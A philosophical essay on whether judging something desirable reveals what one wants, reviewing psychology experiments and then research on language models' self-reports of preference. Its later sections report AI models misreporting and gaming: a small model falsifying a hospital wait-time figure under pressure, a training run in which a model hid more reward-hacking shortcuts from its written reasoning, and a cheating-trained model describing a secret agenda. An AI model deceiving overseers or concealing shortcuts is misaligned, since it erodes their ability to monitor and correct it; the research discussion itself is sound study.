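Someone who follows the desirability rule starts by considering what is good or bad about an option. Psychologists have asked people to do this in writing, by listing reasons for liking or disliking something, and have looked at how their preferences changed. The psychologists were studying decision-making, not Byrne's account, so any conclusion about the desirability rule is an inference from their results.

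### Jams and college courses

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, gave 49 college students five strawberry jams to taste. Expert tasters had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who made a teaching video about the experiment. Half the students wrote why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote why they had chosen their major. The experimenter threw these sheets away, and everyone then rated the jams in private.

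The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks discuss the results in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* (The MIT Press Reader). In the control group, the average correlation between a student's ratings and the experts' was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Among students who had given reasons, it was 0.11.

Someone who prefers the worst-ranked jam disagrees with the experts but may well know which jam they want, so this result doesn't show that the students who gave reasons were wrong about what they wanted. It matters more to Byrne whether the students' reasons matched their ratings. Newell and Shanks point out that they matched very closely, though the students may have been trying to look consistent. The study also included no measure of desire apart from the ratings, so it could not have detected a student who judged one jam better but wanted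 another.

Newell and Shanks also note that most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have mixed up or forgotten some of the tastes. Five students in an early version wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts', but five people are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

In the second study, 243 students read about nine psychology courses, and the "experts" were students who had already taken the courses. AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary of the paper, describes three groups. One only read the information, one wrote reasons for and against taking each course, and one rated whether each piece of information made them more or less likely to take the course. Students who wrote reasons or rated everything were less likely than the control group to register for the recommended courses, and rating everything had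 the larger effect.

Wilson and Schooler think that considering every attribute makes the options seem more alike. This is a problem for Roche's version of the transparency method, which requires a judgement that takes everything into account. A student who gives some weight to every detail, including ones she would normally ignore, might judge all nine courses about equally desirable, though she wants to take some much more than others. Roche could reply that such judgements are usually quick. The problem would then arise only when people go through the considerations one by one.

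The students who wrote reasons are a more interesting case for alignment. According to AcaWiki, their ratings of the courses did not differ significantly from the control group's, but their registrations did. If their judgements stayed the same while their choices changed, their choices no longer followed their judgements. But their ratings may have differed by too little for the study to detect. A student can also register for a course without wanting to take it, just as Byrne's diner went to the tedious dinner.

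### Choosing a poster

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted that people have no reason to care whether experts share their tastes, so they compared each person's choice with that person's later opinion of it. Forty-three female undergraduates looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat clinging to a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Some of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans.

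After the women rated the posters, the experimenter told them they could take one home and left the room while they chose. About 25 days later, a different experimenter reached 40 of them by phone. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up, and planned to keep it. She also asked how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it.

| Measure | Gave reasons | Control |
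|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the art posters (1 to 9) | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters (1 to 9) | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Took an art poster home | 14 of 22 (64%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Later satisfaction (standardised) | −0.26 | 0.26 |

Wilson and colleagues attribute this to some reasons being easier to put into words than others. Most people can say what is funny about a cat on a rope but find it harder to say what is good about a Monet. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and then adopted the opinion their reasons implied. Once the poster was on the wall, they stopped analysing it and their usual taste returned.

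This explanation does not easily account for why women who gave reasons but still took an art poster were also less satisfied than control women who took one. Giving reasons had apparently not changed their minds. But the groups were small and the women had sorted themselves into them by their choice of poster, so the difference may mean little.

When the women chose, their ratings matched the posters they took about equally well in both groups. Giving reasons may have changed both what they thought of the posters and what they wanted, and both may later have changed back. If so, their judgements and desires stayed aligned throughout. A woman who reasoned "the cat poster would be nice to have, so I want it" would have been right when she said it, and her later regret would not show that she was wrong.

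The other possibility is that she wanted the Monet all along and took the cat because she had argued herself into thinking it was better, in which case the desirability rule would have misled her. Wilson and colleagues report that in their earlier studies, the attitudes people expressed after analysing their reasons were poor predictors of what they did later. This fits the second possibility, but also the first, since a desire that changes back will also fail to predict later behaviour. Deciding between them would require a sign of her desire at the time that did not depend on her opinion, such as how long she looked at each poster.

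In either case, slow deliberation is a poor way to find out what one *already* wants. If a woman came in wanting the Monet and listed its merits to check whether she wanted it, she might lose the desire or stop believing that she had it. Barz had the same worry about people who weigh the evidence to find out what they believe.

Byrne could reply that ordinary judgements of desirability are quick. But the women gave an average of only 2.85 reasons for each poster, and the diner in his example considers the food, the decor and the distance, so he can't be safer than they were because he considers fewer things. If he is safer, it may be because he doesn't have to put his reasons into words. He can find the thought of eating the mackerel delicious without being able to say why.

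Wilson and colleagues suggest two other limits on the effect. It should be weak for things like can openers, because people can easily say why they like them. They also found that giving reasons changed ratings much more among women who had taken few art courses than among women who had taken more, though the evidence for this difference was only suggestive. Someone who knows a lot about food should therefore be able to deliberate about dinner fairly safely.

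They add that in earlier experiments, people who focused on their feelings without trying to explain them did not change their attitudes in this way. This is mildly encouraging for Ashwell's proposal that people go by how appealing things look, since a person can notice that a poster appeals to them without giving a reason.

These studies don't show that people choose best without thinking. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis claimed that people choose better between complicated options, such as cars with ten features each, if they spend a few minutes solving anagrams instead of thinking about the choice. Newell and Shanks report that many researchers, including themselves, failed to replicate this. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% picked the "best" option regardless of how they had spent the time.

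One finding from this research slightly favours Byrne. When researchers asked participants how important each feature was to them, most had chosen the option with the highest total by their own standards, whether they had deliberated, solved anagrams or answered at once. So people's choices mostly matched what they valued, at least for imaginary cars described by lists of features.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

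In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to study how people explain their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed the participant a photograph and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he had secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one.

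Participants noticed the switch immediately on only 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13%. Even when the faces were dissimilar and participants could look for as long as they liked, they noticed no more than 27% of switches immediately. Counting switches that participants mentioned only in interviews afterwards, they detected at most 26% overall. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

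People explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, which could not have been their reasons for choosing. Others seemed to be recalling their real choice. One participant, shown a solemn woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled.

Later researchers have found the effect with things other than faces. In *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010), supermarket shoppers compared two jams or two teas, then tasted or smelled their favourite again and explained their choice. The researchers had secretly switched the contents of the containers. Shoppers often missed the switch, even between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam. According to The Psychologist, shoppers with a stronger motive to pay attention were no better at noticing. *Manipulation Detection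 and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) repeated the face experiment on computers with 32 people in Singapore, who noticed the switch immediately on 16.9% of switched trials.

The low detection rates depend partly on which reports are counted. In Singapore, only 12 people reported a switch at the time, but another 12 mentioned one when asked afterwards whether they had noticed any problems. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these later reports may have been guesses. They also say that missing a switch doesn't prove that someone has no memory of how they chose.

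Choice blindness fits Carruthers's view that people interpret themselves, but it threatens the desirability rule less than it may seem to. The question "Why did you choose this one?" is about the cause of a past choice. The desirability rule concerns what people want now, and they can follow it without knowing why they chose anything. A shopper who praises the jam she didn't choose is mistaken about which one she chose a minute ago, and perhaps about which one she preferred.

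The shopper may still be right that she *wants* the jam she rejected. Like Byrne's diner with his two restaurants, she may find both jams delicious and want either of them. In that case, if she tasted the rejected jam, judged it desirable and concluded that she wanted some, she would be right. The experiment is more awkward for a rule by which she learns which jam she *prefers* by judging which is more desirable, because that judgment seems easy to change.

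### Whether the explanation changes the preference

If people come to like what they have been tricked into praising, their judgements and preferences may still match. In *From change blindness to choice blindness*, Johansson, Hall and Sikström (2008) found that people often remembered the switched picture as the one they had chosen. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had people rate the faces and choose between the same pairs again. Participants rated the face they had originally rejected higher than before and became more likely to choose it.

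This result fits the desirability rule better than a change in ratings without a change in choices would have, because it suggests that the trick changed judgement and preference together. However, Taya and colleagues found a flaw in how the Swedish researchers had collected the ratings. Right after each choice, participants rated the face they supposedly preferred before rating the other. Someone who gave the first face a higher score just because it came first would appear to have changed their mind, and might repeat that score later.

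In Singapore, people instead rated all the faces one at a time, in random order, about six minutes after choosing. The table gives the average gap, in standardised units, between ratings of the chosen and rejected faces for the 25 people who rated the faces again about two weeks later.

| After choosing a face, participants... | Gap minutes later | Gap two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| explained nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
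| explained the face they had chosen | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| explained the rejected face as if they had chosen it | 0.38 | 0.55 |

After people explained why they had chosen a face they hadn't actually picked, they favoured the face they had really chosen by less, but on average they still rated it higher. Two weeks later the trick made no difference. The experiment did not include a second choice, so we can't tell whether what people wanted changed along with their ratings. If it didn't, the trick would have made their judgements match their preferences less closely for a few minutes.

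Psychologists have long claimed that choosing something makes people like it more. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of the methods, explains that many experiments could show this effect even if people's preferences hadn't changed. A person's first ratings are imprecise, and their choice reveals a preference that the ratings missed. When they rate the options again, the chosen one may score higher only because they liked it more from the start. This can't explain the difference between the rows of the table, because the researchers chose in advance which trials to switch and put the faces in random order.

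It is less clear why the ratings changed. People who have to explain a choice look for good features in the face in front of them, and they may think better of the face because they find some. They would then have changed their minds about the face, which fits the transparency method well. Alternatively, the false evidence that they chose the face may itself lead them to think they like it, as one would expect if people infer their preferences from their own behaviour.

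*I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan that gives some support to the second explanation. Participants believed that they were responding to options shown too briefly to see, but their choices were really random. They later rated the option they had supposedly chosen more highly, but not if they believed that a computer had made the choice. They had seen no merits in the option when they chose, so believing that the choice was their own must have raised their ratings. But that belief may have led them to like the option more, and if so, their new ratings were correct.

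## A language model that is asked what it wants

To follow the desirability rule, a person needs only a judgement about the world and the concept of wanting. A language model, which developers train on vast amounts of human writing, can produce such judgements, so it could apparently follow the rule too. Suppose a user asks a model whether it wants to be shut down or to help with a spreadsheet. Being shut down isn't something the model would do, so Roche's version of the rule, which covers states of affairs as well as actions, suits the question better than Byrne's. The model could answer in three steps:

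1. It considers the two outcomes. Helping would save the user an evening's work, and shutting the model down would achieve nothing in particular.
2. It judges that helping would be desirable and that being shut down would not.
3. It answers, "I want to help you."

The model never examines its own workings. If the user added that the model had a dangerous fault, it might judge shutdown desirable and, by the same method, answer, "I want to be shut down."

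A language model's answer shows what it wants only if the model's value judgements match whatever drives its choices. Byrne could rely on ordinary experience of people to support such a match, but nobody has a lifetime's experience of language models, so for them the match needs separate evidence.

### What "want" can mean for a model

In one useful sense, a model can want things without being conscious. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models have experiences. On this definition, whether "I want to help you" is true depends on what the model would choose.

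A more demanding definition would require something inside the model that produces the choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in two models by training simple classifiers on their internal activity. It found a pattern that tracked which tasks each model would choose, and strengthening or weakening the pattern in one of them, Gemma-3-27B, could change its choices.

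They also found that a model's preferences depend on the character it is playing. When they told a model to play an evil character, its preferences tended to be the reverse of the usual assistant's, yet a classifier trained on the assistant still predicted the evil character's choices. So "I want to help you" may be true of the assistant but false of another character the same model can play.

### How training can separate judgement from choice

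A model picks up human opinions about what is good when it learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further, rewarding some answers to questions about values as well as success at tasks. These rewards may not shape its judgements and its choices in the same way. The model may end up judging one thing good and pursuing another, like the saleswoman who learned what is good from her parents and what to pursue from working on commission.

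*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether small models act on their own moral judgements. In one scenario, Dana enters the average emergency-room wait for the hospital where she works. The hospital will receive a bonus and keep three jobs, including hers, if the average is under 30 minutes. The true figure is 38. The model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently picked the honest entry when asked which option Dana should choose, but when told "You are Dana", it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

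Across the scenarios he analysed, the model usually took an option it had judged wrong in 19% of cases, compared with 10% when he removed the pressure and 58% when he ordered it to take the wrong option. He had selected scenarios in which the model took the wrong option at least sometimes, so the 19% doesn't show how common this is in general. The difference between 19% and 10% is also within the margin of error, although a finer measure, based on the probability the model gave each option, did show a difference.

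The most relevant result concerns two models built from Llama 3.1. Meta's version acted against its own judgement under pressure, while a version trained by the research institute Ai2 showed no detectable gap between its judgement and its actions. Both had learned from the same human text, so the later training must have made the difference. The models are small, and judging an act right is not quite the same as judging an outcome desirable, but the result shows that developers can't assume a model's judgements will guide its choices.

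Part of the gap arises because the model reasoned before giving its judgement but had to choose an action immediately, by replying with a single letter. When it reasoned about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its judgement. An answer reached by the desirability rule may therefore be a better description of what a model would choose after deliberating than of what it chooses immediately, much as Cortés Bau suggested for people.

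### The same answer from many models

Models trained on similar text may also reach the same judgement even if they differ in other ways. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten American and Chinese models 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. The models chose among courses of action that each expressed a different value, such as security or benevolence. The researchers then calculated how often each model favoured each value. The resulting profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 between pairs of human participants. The profiles are averages, so the models could still have disagreed about individual dilemmas.

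If nearly every model judges that it would be good to accept shutdown when its developers think it necessary, the developers learn little about a particular model when it says "I want that." Suppose that half of all models would interfere with a shutdown if they could, and that 95% of each group give the cooperative answer. A developer who hears that answer should still put the chance that the model would interfere at 50%. If only half of the models that would interfere gave that answer, the chance would fall to about 34%.

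A shared answer can still be true. Wang and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of questions and had them choose which one to answer. The models ranked different kinds of question similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.79. The same training text might produce both a shared judgement and a shared preference, as Roche's common causes do in people. But when the researchers gave the models tools and free time, the models made different choices. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. A judgement that all three shared could not have correctly predicted what each would do.

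Some developers report a new model's preferences in its system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover five features of tasks: helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, agency and urgency. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had models choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 artificial tasks. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted the choices. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any other model tested, and was the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy.

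A model that reasoned only from "helping people is good" would miss that last preference, unless it also judged autonomous tasks more desirable. *Model Welfare*, another summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview's expressed preferences correlated with readings from probes that detect the model's internal representations of emotions. This correlation is some evidence that the preferences are connected to internal states, but it doesn't show that the states produced them.

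### When there is no desire to report

An answer such as "I want to help you" can be wrong because the model has no such desire, because it sincerely reports a desire that differs from the one it has, or because it is insincere. A model is insincere, in a sense that doesn't require consciousness, if it reports its motives differently from how it represents them. A model could follow the desirability rule perfectly and still make either of the first two errors.

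Stated choices alone don't show that a model has desires. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as a fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They found that the answers fit a consistent ranking, and that more capable models were more consistent. They took this as evidence that models develop their own value systems rather than parroting opinions. But a model could give consistent answers because it consistently judges some outcomes better than others, even if those judgements don't influence anything else it does.

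Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings reflect what motivates models. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings correctly predicted about 94% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Other models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

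| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to make an effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, or a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

An appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they were able to do better, but promising them an outcome they ranked highly made no detectable difference. They also responded to the promise of a harmful outcome, so they were not ignoring what the sponsor would fund. Perhaps they did not expect the sponsor to keep its word, or perhaps their rankings affect what they choose but not how hard they work. Either way, a model that says "I want those lives saved" may be reporting a real disposition to choose that outcome, but the statement is no evidence that it will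 do anything more to achieve it.

Some apparent preferences may also come from forcing the model to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares what models endorse in the abstract with what they choose in concrete scenarios. When researchers let the models give neutral answers to the abstract questions, this filtered out weak preferences, and the remaining ones matched the models' choices much better. When the models could also be neutral in the scenarios, many consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between stated preferences and choices fell to around zero or below. The measured gap between the two therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask.

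### When a sincere report is wrong

A model may have a stable disposition and describe it wrongly. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied this with medical decisions. A model read about a patient, estimated the probability *p* that the patient had a disease, and separately chose to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers assumed that the model was trying to keep the expected cost of a mistake low:

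- diagnosing the disease costs (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm;
- ruling it out costs *p* × the cost of a missed case;
- deferring has a fixed cost.

Suppose the probability of disease is 20%, and a false alarm and a deferral each carry a penalty of 1. If the penalty for a missed case is 10, ruling the disease out has an expected penalty of 2 and diagnosing it 0.8, so the model should diagnose. If the penalty for a missed case is 2, ruling the disease out has an expected penalty of 0.4, so the model should rule it out. From many such decisions, the researchers could estimate which penalties best explained a model's behaviour. They also asked each model what penalties it would use. The table shows how often each set of penalties gave the decision the model had made.

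| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

Even without the comparison to the inferred costs, the reports predicted the models' decisions poorly. With three possible decisions, random guesses would be right a third of the time, so GPT-5's report with minimal reasoning did worse than guessing. The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the same decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, which makes their choices easy to predict but reveals little about how they weigh mistakes.

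The models tended to exaggerate how much worse they treated a missed case than a false alarm. One would expect this if they had worked out how much worse a doctor *should* treat a missed case and reported the answer as their own, which is the mistake the desirability rule would produce. Yamin and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they used models from 2025, but the set-up gave the models no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

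Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a standard questionnaire about values. The values that the ten models reported on it correlated only 0.32, on average, with the values they favoured in the Reddit dilemmas. The correlation for the 47 human participants was 0.41, so models are not unusual in this respect. Both measures rely on answers to questions, and choosing advice for a stranger is still a kind of judgement, so the result may show that a model's general and specific judgements differ. If so, the answer a model gets from the desirability rule will depend on which judgement it starts from. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers with their moves in games. Preferences estimated from the answers failed most consistently to predict how much money the models themselves would end up with.

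In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, some of the models' choices are what a model would expect if it reasoned from what is good. The models preferred questions where an answer could be very helpful and avoided those that risked harm. But they also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Given such a question and an otherwise similar one without this feature, a model would choose the second about 86% of the time. A model that judged honesty valuable might conclude that it wanted to answer the uncomfortable question. It might not be entirely wrong, since it could choose one question and still have some desire to answer the other, as with Byrne's diner and his two restaurants. But it would be wrong if it concluded that it preferred the uncomfortable question.

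People can catch such errors in ways a model may not be able to. Sinclair notices himself glancing at the cigarettes, and the person on the sofa knows he intends to stay there. A model answering at the start of a conversation hasn't yet done anything that could contradict its answer. Its developers could show it records of its past choices, but then it would be learning about itself from evidence that anyone else could read.

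### When the report is insincere

Training can also change what a model reports without a matching change in what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model.

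Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning could not affect the penalty, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before.

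If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On this estimate, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but wrote much less about them. Anyone who judged the model by how often it used the words would have thought its conduct was improving when it was getting worse.

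A penalty can make certain words less likely without giving the model any aim of hiding something, so this doesn't prove that the model was insincere. The reasoning also concerned what the model was doing, not what it wanted, but developers could produce the same effect with questions about desire. If they penalised every answer except "I am happy to be shut down", they would probably get that answer, whatever the model did when a shutdown threatened its task. Someone who only heard the answer could not tell whether the model had followed the desirability rule, learned a phrase or concealed a motive.

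### Whether a transparent report counts as introspection

Researchers disagree about what a model must do to introspect. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) require that the model's report accurately describe one of its internal states and that a causal process link that state to the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They concluded that it was imitating what human writers say.

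They were more positive about a question about *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Gemini could not read the setting directly, but in one example it used the consistency and unadventurousness of its recent answers to estimate, correctly, that its temperature was low. They counted this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting had affected the text, which had in turn affected the report.

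A report that follows the belief rule would meet these conditions, because the belief that it is raining leads to the report "I believe that it is raining". It is less clear whether a report that follows the desirability rule would. The report "I want to help" comes from a judgement that helping is desirable, and the model's disposition to help may have played no part in that judgement. If training produced both the judgement and the disposition, the report would be accurate but connected to the disposition only by a common cause. Comșa and Shanahan's definition might allow this, though they also say that a report should rest on the model's internal activity at the time. The report would more clearly meet the conditions if the disposition had influenced the judgement, as desires do on Ashwell's view, by making things look valuable.

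Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this standard is too low. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows the person the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but they have not introspected. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be a process that gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

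In tests of four models on the temperature question, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models shown the same prompt and sentence. They were using general knowledge about what kind of text goes with each setting.

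A transparent report would usually fail this test even if it were true, because an outsider could judge that helping the user is desirable and predict that the model wants to help. This is Doyle's challenge to Byrne again, and the reply that desirability varies from person to person is less useful here. If a model had unusual values, an outsider could ask it which outcome would be better and infer what it wants from the answer. This would be about as easy as asking the model what it wants, and just as reliable.

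Song and colleagues have a practical reason to require more than Byrne's peculiar access. If models could introspect, their reports might save developers some of the work of examining them from outside, but a report that adds nothing to the model's value judgement can't do that.

Later work keeps to this stricter idea. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares privileged access to knowing that one is hungry without observing one's own behaviour, and asks whether a model's report depends on states that outsiders can't observe or on an inference from public evidence. The claim that helping people is good is public evidence. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes a more promising result by Felix Binder and colleagues, who found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour. This suggests that models have some information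 about themselves that outsiders lack, but a model that used it to report a desire would not be relying only on what is desirable.

A more direct test is to change something inside a model and see whether its reports change too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that inserted representations into models' internal activity. The models sometimes reported on them correctly but usually failed. Researchers could insert the pattern that Gilg and colleagues used to change a model's choices, then ask the model what it wants and what would be desirable. If its choices changed but neither answer did, its report of what it wants would depend on its value judgement and not on what was driving its choices. If it reported the new want while its value judgement stayed the same, it would be learning what it wants in some way other than the desirability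 rule.

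## Language models trained to have a known preference and then asked about it

Researchers can train a language model to prefer something, confirm the preference from its choices, and then ask about it in a new conversation. They can then check the model's report against a known answer, which nobody can do with a person's report of a desire. Sinclair's glances at his co-worker's purse suggest that he wants a cigarette, but nobody gave him that craving and recorded its strength.

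A correct answer could have at least three explanations. The model might find the trained option attractive and say so, as the transparency method implies. Something inside the model might detect the state that drives its choices, as on the inner-sense view. Or the model might infer its preference from its own outputs. Asking in a new conversation makes the last explanation less likely, because the model can't look back at its earlier choices.

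### Risky bets, insecure code and a secret word

Jan Betley and colleagues used this method in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), they trained models on examples of either risk-seeking or risk-averse choices. The examples never described the model as liking or disliking risk, but the models could report their tendency fairly accurately. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the experiments on open models.

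| What the training rewarded | A typical question | Answers that matched the training |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" | 100% |
| Writing code with security flaws | "Do you write secure or insecure code?" | 82% |
| Getting a user to say "ring" without saying it first | "What word do you want the user to say?" | 72% |
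| The same with "spring" | The same | 68% |

The question about the secret word is most directly about a desire. One version listed ten words to choose from, so a model guessing at random would be right a tenth of the time.

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that they could replace the training with a single fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity. A model with the pattern for risk described itself as risk-seeking every time. When they instead added a pattern taken from the insecure-code training, the model described itself as risk-seeking in only about 10% of its answers about risk. This gives a rough baseline for the other results and shows that the patterns do not simply make a model claim any trait it is asked about.

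The transparency method has trouble explaining the result for insecure code. A model that considered which kind of code would be good to write should choose secure code and report that it writes secure code. The method could give the right answer only if the training had also changed what the model judges good, but the researchers asked how secure the code was, not whether such code was desirable. A simpler explanation is that the fixed pattern may make risky options more likely when the model chooses and the word "risk" more likely when it describes itself. The choice and the report would then have a common cause, and the model would not need to judge or detect anything.

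Such reports are also less stable than the percentages suggest. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models with narrow training of this kind about their goals. One model, trained on examples of cheating at its tasks, said in one answer that it aimed to dominate. In another, it denied having hidden goals and then described a secret "Omega Protocol" that made it put user engagement ahead of accuracy. The paper suggests that the original model's strong tendency to sound harmless persists and competes with the new training.

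### Reporting how much each feature matters

Plunkett and colleagues wanted more than a one-word answer. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between things of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth. Every option had five features, and the researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and +100 for each feature. To score an option, they scaled each feature from 0 to 1, multiplied it by its weight and added up the results. The character always chose the option with the higher score.

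Suppose Macbeth's weights are +100 for ceiling height and −50 for floor area, and two condos differ only in these two features. The first scores 0.8 for height and 0.6 for area, which gives 80 − 30 = 50. The second scores 0.5 and 0.2, which gives 50 − 10 = 40, so he takes the first. Common sense would not reveal that he prefers less floor area.

The researchers trained two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training data never included the weights. The researchers then used new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily it was weighting each feature.

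The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without the training, the same models' reports correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not guessing from general knowledge. When the researchers then trained them to report the correct weights for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people in similar tests is about 0.80.

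The transparency method fits this experiment well. A model asked about two condos could evaluate them as Macbeth would, notice that the high ceiling counts for a lot, and report a large weight. But a model that used an inner detector would give the same answer. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to know which method the models use, and add that learning the preferences may simply have given the models a disposition to report them. The preferences may also be Macbeth's and not the model's, in which case knowing that he likes high ceilings is knowledge about a character, like knowing that he kills Duncan, rather than self-knowledge.

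Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, whose workings they could examine. Models of every size in the Qwen3 family learned to make the right choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, came to report its preferences accurately. Even that model learned to choose long before it learned to report:

| Stage of training | Match between choices and intended preferences | Match between reports and choices |
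|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The researchers never trained it to report anything. To find out what had changed, they examined the 64 layers through which the model processes text in sequence. In versions that reported badly, the layers that mattered most for choosing were around layer 49, while those that mattered most for reporting were around layer 38. In versions that reported well, both were around layer 38. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if training stores it in layers early enough for the model's existing machinery for putting things into words to use it. They tested this on a smaller model that had failed to report its preferences. When they allowed training to change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate.

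This gives some support to Byrne's idea of economy. If the suggestion is right, the model needs no abilities for learning about itself beyond those it already uses to describe other things. But this does not show that the model reaches its report by judging what is desirable. It might use those abilities to put the preference into words directly, which would be closer to inner sense.

The experiment also tests whether a report has the same cause as the behaviour it describes. Atkinson and colleagues scored how far each model used the same components for choosing and reporting. The average was 0.34 for 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 for 32 that did not. The scores overlapped, so the test can distinguish groups but can't establish that an individual model's reports and choices share a cause. An accurate model with a low score may be what they call a "correct confabulator", which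 gives true reports for reasons unconnected with its choices. Researchers have replicated Plunkett's finding, though it depends on the model's size and on the method and length of training.

### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model knows things about itself that another model could not learn from watching it. Models had to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter of the answer or whether they would choose the option that made more money. They had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

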